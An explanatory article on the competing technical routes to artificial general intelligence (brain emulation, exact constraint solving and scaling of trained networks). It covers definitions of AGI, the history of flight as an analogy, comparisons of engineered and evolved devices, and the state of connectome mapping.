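# Competing technical routes to artificial general intelligence and their main obstacles

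## What are the proposed routes to general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Unlike a chess program, which outplays every human at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI could play chess, complete a tax return and work through an unfamiliar physics problem. Many researchers expect someone to build such a system, and a few think someone already has, but they disagree about the method. Some want to reproduce how the brain works. Others hope to state problems precisely and have a program solve them exactly. Most of the funding goes to a third method, training ever larger programs on ever more data.

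Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. For years, only a small group of enthusiasts used it. Goertzel recalls that people considered anyone who talked of real thinking machines "a nutcase" (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, September 2026).

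### How high is the bar?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out that neither definition specifies which human is meant, who could be the best in the world at the task, an average person, or anybody picked at random. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar chose a strict comparison in 2023, defining AGI as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes their wording among its sample definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses a much looser standard, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In his view, generality and skill are separate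 dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

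Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. As the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test. If generality is enough, training large models had already produced AGI years before Astra. On the ten-ability scale, a system that cannot store new long-term memories can score at most 90%, however good its mathematics, so the verdict depends on whether Astra can store them, which GPT-5 could not. On Suleyman and Bhaskar's wording, a system is not AGI if even one human expert still beats it at one skill.

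Forecasts also depend on how general AI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that much disagreement remains even when people share a definition.

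General AI may be better measured in grades than by a yes-or-no threshold. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme grades systems against skilled adults across most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Grading leaves open which tasks to include, and whoever claims that a system has reached a level usually picks them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection to every definition based on beating humans at most tasks, because the performance is only as general as the task set.

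Most of these definitions are neutral about method. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten cognitive faculties by what a system accomplishes, deliberately ignoring how, so a copied brain, a perfect solver and a trained network could all pass. Some research definitions do take method into account. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and Pei Wang defines it as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under either definition, a program would rate lower if it reached its answers by exhaustive search or by first training on most of the internet. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, criticizes current models for needing so much training data. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would have been trained on far less text than a person has read.

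### Three sources for a design

The first route is to reproduce what human brains do, since they are the only known case of general intelligence. In the most literal version, brain emulation, researchers would map a brain's neurons and the connections between them (a map called a connectome), measure how each component responds to its inputs, and simulate the brain on a computer. A model with the right parts and the right causal behaviour should have the brain's abilities, even if nobody understands why they arise. A looser version, brain-inspired AI, borrows the brain's algorithms or organisation without copying an actual brain.

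The second route starts from a formal specification. Many intellectual tasks amount to finding something that meets stated conditions, such as a proof of a theorem in under a thousand lines, a timetable with no clashes, or a molecule that fits a given receptor. A constraint solver is a program that searches for such a thing or proves that none exists. Learning can also take this form, as a search for the smallest circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that reproduces all the observations so far. That circuit is a compact theory of the data and may well predict the next observation. Proponents argue that a solver fast enough on every such problem would look a lot like a general intelligence.

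In the third route, scaling, the design comes from training on data. Engineers choose a flexible kind of program, usually a neural network, and a measure of error. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program until it makes few errors, without the engineers writing down how to translate French or find a bug. They repeat the process with a bigger program and more data. The result is an approximation, and no particular answer is guaranteed to be right.

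Each route would need something different to read a handwritten 7. The first would have to rebuild the visual system of someone who can read. The second would need an exact definition of which arrangements of ink count as a 7, which nobody has managed to write. The third needs tens of thousands of labelled examples. For a hospital rota with forty hard rules, the second route is a better fit than the third, because the rules are easy to specify and a small error can leave a ward without a nurse.

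### Neural networks and compute

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, usually passes the sum through a simple fixed function, and sends the result to other units. Training sets the weights. For example, a single unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and 1, and no extra function outputs 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the right answer is 3, the output is 1 too low, so both weights should rise, the first by twice as much because its input is twice as large. Raising each weight by a tenth of (error × input) gives 0.7 and 1.1, and the output becomes 2.5, which halves the error. Training a large model repeats this process with billions of weights or more over an enormous number of examples, using calculus to work out how much each weight deep in the network contributed to the error.

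Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Researchers usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. The small unit above used three FLOP to produce its output. (People also use "compute" to mean the hardware, as Sarma and colleagues do.) The totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 317 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips, four orders of magnitude more, would finish in under twelve days if none sat idle.

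### SAT, P and NP

The standard constraint problem is SAT, short for satisfiability. Given a logical formula, can some assignment of true and false to its variables make the whole formula true? Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy may come to a meeting, and let A, B and C stand for "Ann comes" and so on. Three rules apply. Ann or Ben must be there. If Ann comes, Cy comes. Ben and Cy refuse to sit in one room. As a formula:

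(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

One could try all eight assignments of the three variables, but it is quicker to guess one value and follow the consequences. If A is true, the second rule makes C true and the third makes B false. The first rule already holds, so Ann and Cy come and Ben stays home. If A is false, the first rule makes B true and the third makes C false, so Ben comes alone. The formula is therefore satisfiable in exactly two ways.

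If we add the rules that Ben will not come without Ann and that Ann will not come if Cy does, each rule eliminates one of the two solutions, and the formula becomes unsatisfiable. We can prove that the original formula is satisfiable by showing one assignment and checking it against three rules, but proving that the longer formula is unsatisfiable requires ruling out every case. This is easy with three variables, but thirty variables have about a billion assignments, and three hundred have about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

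Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of problems that some method solves in time that grows as a power of the size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers can be checked that fast, given the right hint. SAT is in NP because an assignment that satisfies the formula serves as the hint. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, meaning that any problem in NP can be rewritten as a SAT formula without becoming unreasonably longer, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

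Most specialists believe that no such method exists, meaning that P and NP differ, but for half a century nobody could prove it either way. Claims that a famous problem remains open can now go out of date quickly. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in the weekly commentary *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

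### Other ways to divide the field

Goertzel's essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI" leaves out scaling and proposes a cognition-level, a brain-level and a chemistry-level approach, as listed in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 072*. He regards deep neural networks as a useful component, but thinks that on their own they learn surface patterns from huge data sets and abstract too little to handle unfamiliar situations. The cognition-level path, which he describes in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, starts with the functions that psychologists distinguish in the mind, such as planning, working memory, and separate long-term memories for facts and for skills. It finds a good algorithm for each function and runs them all on one shared web of knowledge, so that each can access the others' unfinished work and help with it. His project, OpenCog Hyperon, follows this plan. The brain-level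 path calls for large simulations with far more realistic neurons than today's networks have, and he concedes that neuroscientists lack the instruments to record what such a simulation would have to match.

OpenCog is an example of a cognitive architecture, a hand-designed arrangement of mental modules. Surveys of the field often list cognitive architectures next to brain emulation and next to AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives the shorter ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs, including ones that never halt. With Legg, Hutter later turned the idea into a measure of intelligence:

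Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the agent's expected reward in each, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, and simple environments count most. A weakness of the measure is that K depends on the programming language one assumes. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a suitable choice of language makes any software agent optimal by this measure.

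Other lists divide the routes much more finely. *Shots on Goal*, a personal blog post by fchaubard, collects the theories that people are actively pursuing and gives a training recipe and an architecture sketch for each, so most of them are subdivisions of the learning route.

Grouping the routes by the source of the design is useful because each source can fail in a different way. The necessary biological measurements may be impossible to obtain, a specification may be impossible to write or too slow to solve, and data and chips may run short. Not every approach fits neatly into one group. AIXI is closest to exact solving, since it is a perfect specification with no workable method for carrying it out. Hybrids such as OpenCog fit more than one group, as do neural networks, which began as simplified models of nerve cells.

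### Obstacles of principle, engineering and cost

People who doubt a route often say that it "can't work", and they may mean any of three things. An obstacle of principle comes from mathematics or physics, and no amount of money or ingenuity can remove it. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. An engineering obstacle is one that nobody yet knows how to overcome, though no known law rules out a solution. Goertzel's missing brain-recording instruments are an example, and one good invention could supply them. An obstacle of cost means that people know what to do but cannot pay for it. A training run a hundred times larger than today's needs only a hundred times the compute, and the price of compute is falling.

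The line between practical and fundamental limits is not always clear. Trying 2 × 10^90 assignments one after another is possible in principle, but no conceivable amount of computing would be enough to do it. A cleverer search may still solve a particular formula. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out a method that is fast on every SAT formula, but it would leave open how fast a solver can be on the formulas that engineers actually have.

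## How well has copying nature worked in engineering?

Brain emulation would be an extreme case of biomimicry, which means designing technology by copying the structures or principles of living things. People debating it often cite precedents from other fields. Supporters argue that engineers should copy the brain because it is the only known working example of general intelligence. Opponents reply that technology can match a natural ability without copying how nature does it, as aeroplanes do by flying without flapping their wings.

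Whether engineers reached a working design by copying nature is a historical question, separate from how the design's measured performance compares with nature's. A solar panel works nothing like a leaf, yet it converts a larger share of the sunlight that hits it. A dialysis machine also works little like a kidney, but it uses far more energy than one.

### What the inventors of the aeroplane took from birds

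Early designers of flying machines copied birds' flapping wings. Leonardo da Vinci watched birds for years and modelled his machines on their anatomy (Vazquez, *Welcome to the New Journal Biomimetics*, 2016), and inventors kept building flapping machines for centuries after him. One obstacle was a lack of muscle power. Kokotajlo estimates in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that fit people at their best produce about a tenth as much power per kilogram of muscle as birds do. The pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross did cross the English Channel in 1979, but it had a fixed wing, a propeller and a carbon-fibre frame.

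In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a flying machine with a fixed wing to hold it up and separate paddles to push it forward. He copied the bird's wing but not its flapping, which gives a bird both lift and thrust.

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, took the shape of his wings from birds. He measured the forces on flat and curved surfaces, found that a gentle curve like that of a stork's wing gave much more lift than a flat surface, and published the results in 1889. From 1891 he made some 2,000 glides, steering by swinging his body. In 1896 his glider stalled and he died from the fall. He had hoped to power later machines with flapping wingtips but never got that to work.

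The Wright brothers built on Lilienthal's work and on observations of buzzards. Wilbur Wright noticed that a buzzard tipped by a gust seemed to right itself by twisting the tips of its wings, so the brothers built gliders whose wings the pilot could twist with cables. This gave them much better control over roll than Lilienthal got by shifting his weight.

Watching birds did not help with the next problem. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. The formula they used was

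L = k · S · v² · C

where L is the lift, S the area of the wing, v the speed of the air over it, C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the density of air. Engineers had used 0.005 for k since the eighteenth century (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The Wrights found that it was nearer 0.0033, which alone cuts the predicted lift by a third. Most of the remaining shortfall came from applying Lilienthal's coefficients to a wing of a different shape. They built a small wind tunnel, tested some 200 model wings in it, and made their own tables.

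From these tables they calculated that they would need an engine of at least 8 horsepower. No manufacturer would supply one light enough, so their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one that gave about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms. They designed the propeller, which has no counterpart in birds, as a wing that travels in a circle. The aircraft flew in December 1903. They took its curved wings and twisting wingtips from birds, but developed nearly everything else through measurement and machine-shop work. Orville Wright later compared learning to fly from birds with learning magic from a magician, since the tricks are easy to see once you know what to look for.

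### Close copies, and a design with no living model

Some inventions stay much closer to their model. Velcro copies the hooked seed heads of burdock, and Julian Vincent, in *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?* (2007), treats it as the archetype of biomimicry. An even closer copy comes from the wood wasp, which drills into timber to lay its eggs. Its egg-laying tube has toothed parts that take turns gripping the wood and advancing, which lets the wasp drive a very thin tube into hard material without the tube buckling. A surgeon guiding a thin probe through the brain faces a similar problem. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, argues that engineers can derive an endoscope for use inside the skull from the wasp's tube "with little change".

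In both cases the useful part was small, visible and separable from the rest of the organism, so engineers could copy burdock's hooks, for example, without understanding how the plant grows.

Nuclear reactors are at the other extreme, since no known organism gets its energy by splitting atoms. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, worked out the conditions for a chain reaction from measurements and theory, and had a reactor running in Chicago by December 1942, without a living example to show that it could be done.

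A list of successes cannot show how often copying nature works, because nobody records the failures alongside them. Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, found a 12% similarity between biology and technology, but that figure does not measure how often copying succeeds.

They started from TRIZ, a Russian problem-solving system that the inventor Genrich Altshuller and his helpers drew from about three million patents. Altshuller thought that a good invention resolves a conflict, in which improving one property of a thing makes another worse. For example, a thicker wing is stiffer but also heavier. His matrix lists the same 39 properties along its rows and columns, as *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV* explains. An engineer finds the cell for the two properties in conflict and reads off which of 40 "inventive principles" have resolved it before. The principles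 include using a composite material and making a part porous, either of which might help with the wing.

Vincent's team reduced the 39 properties to six: substance, structure, energy, space, time and information. They worked through 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions to see which principles living things use. Organisms and engineers used similar methods for the same type of problem 12% of the time. They differ, for instance, in how they measure the strain in a part. An engineer usually attaches a separate gauge and avoids drilling a hole, since cracks start at holes. Insects and their relatives have specially shaped holes in the most heavily loaded parts of their outer skeleton, and sense the load from how the holes deform. Vincent says these holes are safe and considerably more sensitive than a strain gauge.

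Engineers and organisms differed most in their use of energy. At sizes from a micrometre to a centimetre, engineers solved 70% of problems by changing something about energy, such as heating a reaction to speed it up, while organisms did so no more than 5% of the time. (*Organismal Design and Biomimetics* gives the engineers' figure as 60%.) Organisms rely more on information and structure. They build themselves at body temperature, mostly from two families of polymer (proteins and polysaccharides), while engineers can use furnaces and choose from more than 350 polymers.

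The 12% is not a success rate, because the inventors in the patent sample were mostly not trying to copy nature, and the biological and engineered solutions both work. Calculating a success rate would require a list of attempts to copy nature, including abandoned ones. Vincent concludes from the low overlap that engineers are neglecting good ideas, but one could equally conclude that they have managed very well without them, or that many of nature's methods only make sense for something that has to grow from an egg.

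### How engineered devices compare with evolved ones

The best-known attempt to put an overall figure on performance is an informal document from before 2021. Scott Alexander credits it to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, in a 2022 post reproduced in the *Nature* entry of an online archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano asked how much energy or mass an engineered device needs to match the performance of its biological counterpart, and his typical answer was 100 to 1,000 times as much. Manufacturing added a further factor of 100 to 10,000, so making an engineered device with the same performance takes 10,000 to 10 million times as much energy.

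His summary table does not always match the calculations below it. In powers of ten:

| Device | Measure | Summary table | Calculation in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 worse | 2 to 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better | "A little bit" better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay its energy cost | 4 worse | 4 worse |
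| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its energy cost | 2 worse | 3 worse |
| V100 chip | Calculation per watt | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| V100 chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse | 5 worse |
| Light sensor | Overall performance for its power | 3 to 4 worse | About 3 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 worse | No calculation |

The dialysis row shows how Christiano made his estimates. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts and a patient needs it for about 10 of the 168 hours in a week, so its average draw is about 170 watts. The whole body uses about 80 watts and kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass, so he guessed that they use about half a watt. By this estimate, dialysis uses about 340 times as much power as the kidneys, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude more.

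The weak step is the guess about the kidneys' energy use, which is much higher than their weight suggests. Physiologists usually put it at somewhat under a tenth of the body's resting total. At 8%, the kidneys would use 6.4 watts, and the gap between them and a dialysis machine would shrink to a factor of 27, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. But dialysis replaces only part of what kidneys do, so a machine that did the whole job might use much more energy. The row could easily be off by a factor of ten either way.

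The manufacturing figures are rougher still. Christiano usually converted the price of a device to energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which counts wages and profits as energy. He warned that this might make evolution look better by up to an order of magnitude. He also overestimated the area of a solar panel when comparing its weight with that of leaves. He assumed that a 40-pound panel of 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, covers about 10 square metres, and concluded that leaves are 50 times lighter for their area. Such a panel covers about 1.5 square metres, so the factor should be about 350.

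The chip row matters most for AI, but it is dated because it uses Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. Christiano assumed that the brain does the equivalent of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second on 20 watts, a figure he called aggressive. He put the V100 at 50 trillion on 300 watts, so the brain does 300 times as much computation per watt. He then cut this ratio by a factor of about ten, partly because the chip moves more data per operation and works at higher precision than a brain seems to need. That left the brain ahead by a factor of about 30, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

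Nvidia's 2024 B200 has an advertised peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second at the same 16-bit precision and draws about 1,000 watts. Christiano's figure for the V100 was 40% of its advertised peak, and the same discount gives the B200 900 trillion. This reduces the brain's advantage per watt from 300 times to about 56, or to between five and six after his tenfold correction. By his method, the row should now read "a little under 1 worse". The manufacturing gap also narrows unless a B200 costs more than about $50,000 to make, because one or two B200s would match a brain, whereas he needed 20 V100s at $3,000 each.

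Christiano was struck by how consistent the gap was across such different devices. It might be similar everywhere because evolution and engineers are both still far from the best designs physics allows, so that the gap mostly reflects how much searching each has done. But then engineers should also be catching up at similar speeds everywhere, and they don't seem to be. According to Christiano's own history notes, calculation per watt improved roughly tenfold every five years after 2000, while the price of solar panels took about half a century to fall a hundredfold. The gap may therefore not stay consistent from one decade to the next.

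Ajeya Cotra used the comparison in *Biological Anchors*, her 2020 forecast of when someone could afford to train a human-level AI. From reference points such as kidneys, leaves and the V100 chip, she estimated that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She then weighed this against a second comparison, between AI systems and animals, and settled on a penalty of one order of magnitude. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), objected that most of these reference points had little to do with the state of learning algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This seems right, since even the chip comparison, which does change quickly, reflects progress in hardware and not in learning algorithms. By March 2026, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) said that her central estimate,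 in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". The penalty was only one of many inputs, though, so the forecast's failure is little evidence about whether the penalty was right.

### Butterflies, albatrosses and a solar aircraft

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, made a more careful comparison for flight alone. It compared two animals with nine machines, and added a tenth machine in 2022. It measured the distance each flew per unit of energy. It also multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass, to account for the extra energy a heavier flyer needs.

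In the original study, animals beat machines on both measures. The wandering albatross scored 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule, against 0.61 for the best machine, the Boeing 747-400. On distance alone, the monarch butterfly managed about 350,000 metres per kilojoule, against 32 for the best machine, a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. *Flights of wonder*, the post that announced the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won" and noted that a monarch can probably fly 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. Some of the butterfly data are weaker, because they come from a 1979 study in which researchers estimated how monarchs perform by weighting dead ones with plasticine and throwing them across a room.

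The Airbus Zephyr S, a very light solar-powered drone, was added late. It scored 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule, about 50 times the albatross's score, which reversed the result on that measure. Ignoring mass, it travelled 1,490 metres per kilojoule, far more than the other machines, but the butterfly travelled more than 200 times as far on the same energy.

Basic physics casts doubt on the reversal. An aircraft in level flight has to overcome drag, which equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. The energy it spends is the drag times the distance, divided by the efficiency of its engine and propeller. Rearranging gives:

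mass × distance / energy = efficiency × (lift / drag) / 9.8

Multiplying a score by 9.8 therefore gives the lift-to-drag ratio times the efficiency. For the 747 the result is 6, which is about right for an airliner with a ratio of 17 and engines that turn 35% of the fuel's energy into useful work. For the Zephyr it is nearly 1,100. The best sailplanes ever built have a ratio of about 70, so even with a perfect motor the Zephyr could not score more than about 7 (70 divided by 9.8).

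The most likely explanation is that the energy total leaves out sunlight. AI Impacts says the final scores exclude energy gained from solar power or air currents. This also helps the albatross, whose score of 22 is roughly its lift-to-drag ratio. That score treats its muscles as if they wasted no energy, but muscles lose most of their energy as heat, and the wind supplies much of the energy for its flight. The Zephyr's lead therefore shows that it can collect a lot of solar energy, but not whether it flies more efficiently than an albatross.

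AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence. The sample is small, and none of the flyers was optimised purely for these measures. An albatross also has to feed and reproduce, and a 747 has to carry hundreds of people at 900 kilometres an hour, which no bird could do.

### Does the brain's complexity show that AGI is hard?

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that the brain's advantages over computers are almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build. Sceptics often point out that brains run on 20 watts, learn from little data, grow new connections and recover from injury, and that nobody fully understands how. Kokotajlo replies that natural selection tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work. In his thought experiment, a very simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, is enough for AGI.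 Human brains would still look as they do, because a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would bring many more chances to die. Evolution also already tests millions of individuals in every generation, so clever refinements take few extra resources to accumulate.

Evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a person thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and expects the brain to be complicated with probability 0.95 if AGI is easy and 0.99 if it is hard. Learning that the brain is complicated should then raise their probability that AGI is hard from 50% to only 51%.

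Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. Aeroplanes arrived within a few years of the 1890s, when a sceptic could still have said, correctly, that nobody knew how birds soar without flapping, steer through gusts and repair their own wings. Kokotajlo guessed that too little engine power per kilogram had held inventors back, and that flight came soon after engines caught up with bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data on historical engines and found that the two events did fall at about the same time. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

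Kokotajlo acknowledges that the data have gaps. Many early engines have no recorded power or weight, most of the steam figures use the weight of the whole locomotive, and the bird figure comes from one species. Power was also not enough for flight. In 1903 Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights, had an engine of about 52 horsepower that weighed under 100 kilograms, nearly four times the Wrights' power per kilogram, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice. Still, others were flying in Europe by 1906, so Kokotajlo's claim about the decade still holds.

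It is harder to generalise from flight, because Kokotajlo chose a success story. Nuclear fusion is a less encouraging case. The sun shows that it works, and physicists have long known which temperatures and pressures they need, but seventy years of effort have not produced a commercial power station. Christiano's comparison has a related bias, since it covers only devices that engineers managed to build. He says that for many organs a hundredfold loss of efficiency would make an artificial version useless, so few people try. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (AI Impacts, 2019) lists 32 problems that both evolution and engineers have tackled, from jumping to storing energy. For each problem, AI Impacts plans to examine how closely the first engineered design to match nature's performance resembled nature's design. That would be the right test of whether flight is typical,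 but the project page still reports no results. Kokotajlo calls his evidence weak and asks for this kind of survey.

Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-like intelligence seems to have evolved once. This point does not depend on how complicated the brain is, so Kokotajlo's argument does not apply to it.

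Intelligence also has no agreed measure comparable to lift. The Wrights could test a model wing on a balance and see within minutes whether it was better than the last one, and everyone agreed on what counted as staying in the air. AI researchers disagree about what AGI is and how to measure progress toward it. Kokotajlo proposes size and training time as the counterparts of engine power, but concedes that he has not argued for the choice.

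The physics of flight was also much better known. A full theory of the wing came later, but the Wrights knew that lift had to equal weight and thrust had to equal drag, and they could estimate the horsepower they needed before they had an engine. Nobody can do the same for AGI. According to the *Nature* entry, Cotra's six methods of estimating the computation needed to train a human-level AI gave results from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, a range of seventeen orders of magnitude.

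These replies weaken the prediction that AGI will follow soon after computers match the brain in size and training, but they do little to support the sceptic's list. Kokotajlo asks anyone who cites a feature of the brain to show that AGI needs it and that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. His own example of a feature that might meet both conditions is learning from little data. An AI that learned slowly could still drive trucks, because driving data are plentiful, but it might never learn to run a company, since the world would change faster than it gathered experience. Kokotajlo thinks this argument is good but is not convinced by it, because someone in 1895 could have said much the same about energy efficiency or control in flight. Aeroplanes did not need a bird's efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it had looked. Within a year of his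 essay, the program EfficientZero matched typical human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. This shows that machines can learn quickly in a small, fixed world, but not that they could learn to run a company.

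## Can a brain be copied into a computer?

Nobody has yet convincingly emulated any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. But researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's entire central nervous system, and models based on such maps have correctly predicted how parts of a fly's brain respond.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's inner workings at a chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. It gives the example of a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone. The distinction matters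 for AGI because an emulation should cope with unfamiliar situations as well as the original brain does, whereas a simulation may fail in situations that differ from its training data.

### From living tissue to a running model

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. When enough signals arrive close together, a typical neuron's voltage crosses a threshold and it sends a brief pulse, or spike, down its output fibre. The spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the neurons on the other side of the synapses more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition).

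To map the wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into very thin slices. The slices capture the brain at a single moment, after all electrical activity has stopped, and give no direct record of which connections were growing stronger or weaker.

Next they image the slices with electron microscopes. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, ran seven microscopes for 13 months to image the central nervous system of one male fruit fly. This produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres across, from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. Such greyscale images show the shapes of cells and synapses but very little about the molecules in them, such as the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells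 the tissue in a polymer so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Researchers can also label chosen proteins with fluorescent dyes, which recovers some of the missing molecular information.

Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images. One program starts from a single point and keeps adding neighbouring points that seem to belong to the same cell. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or fuses two neurons into one, so people have to proofread the result.

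Even a finished map has gaps. In the male fly, the software detected 312 million receiving sites at synapses, but about 18% of its detections were false, and it missed about 19% of the real sites. Only 40.1% of the connections have both ends on proofread neurons, mostly because the receiving ends sit on fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives a total of 125 million connections because it counts only those with both ends on proofread neurons.

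A model also needs a sign (excitatory or inhibitory) and a strength for each connection. Software predicts each neuron's neurotransmitter, which usually indicates the sign. Modellers estimate strength by counting synapses, assuming that ten have twice the effect of five. The count doesn't measure how much current each synapse passes or how long the signal takes to arrive.

Recordings from living brains can help fill in these numbers. To get both the recordings and the wiring from the same animal, researchers have to make the recordings first. The most common large-scale method, calcium imaging, uses proteins that glow when a neuron is active. It can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1% of the brain, but usually takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to catch individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes are fast enough but can record a few thousand neurons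 at most. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, for minutes or hours at a time.

Recording methods fall far short of what larger brains require. Reading a million mouse neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the rate needed for the whole mouse brain at 14 billion, 700 times as much.

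With these data, modellers represent each neuron with equations. The simplest model, a point neuron, has a single voltage for the whole cell and leaves out its shape. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments, each with its own ion channels, but every extra channel adds parameters that modellers must measure or guess.

Finally, researchers connect the model to a virtual body so that it can sense the results of its movements. They must decide what signals each sense organ sends to the brain and how strongly each motor neuron makes a muscle contract. If they set these links by hand or by training, the body may move realistically even when the brain model is unrealistic.

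### How much detail and computing power would it take?

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. They listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum behaviour, and estimated the computing power that a human brain would need in real time at most of them. Five of their estimates show the range:

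| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spikes in each neuron | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrical currents in parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 |

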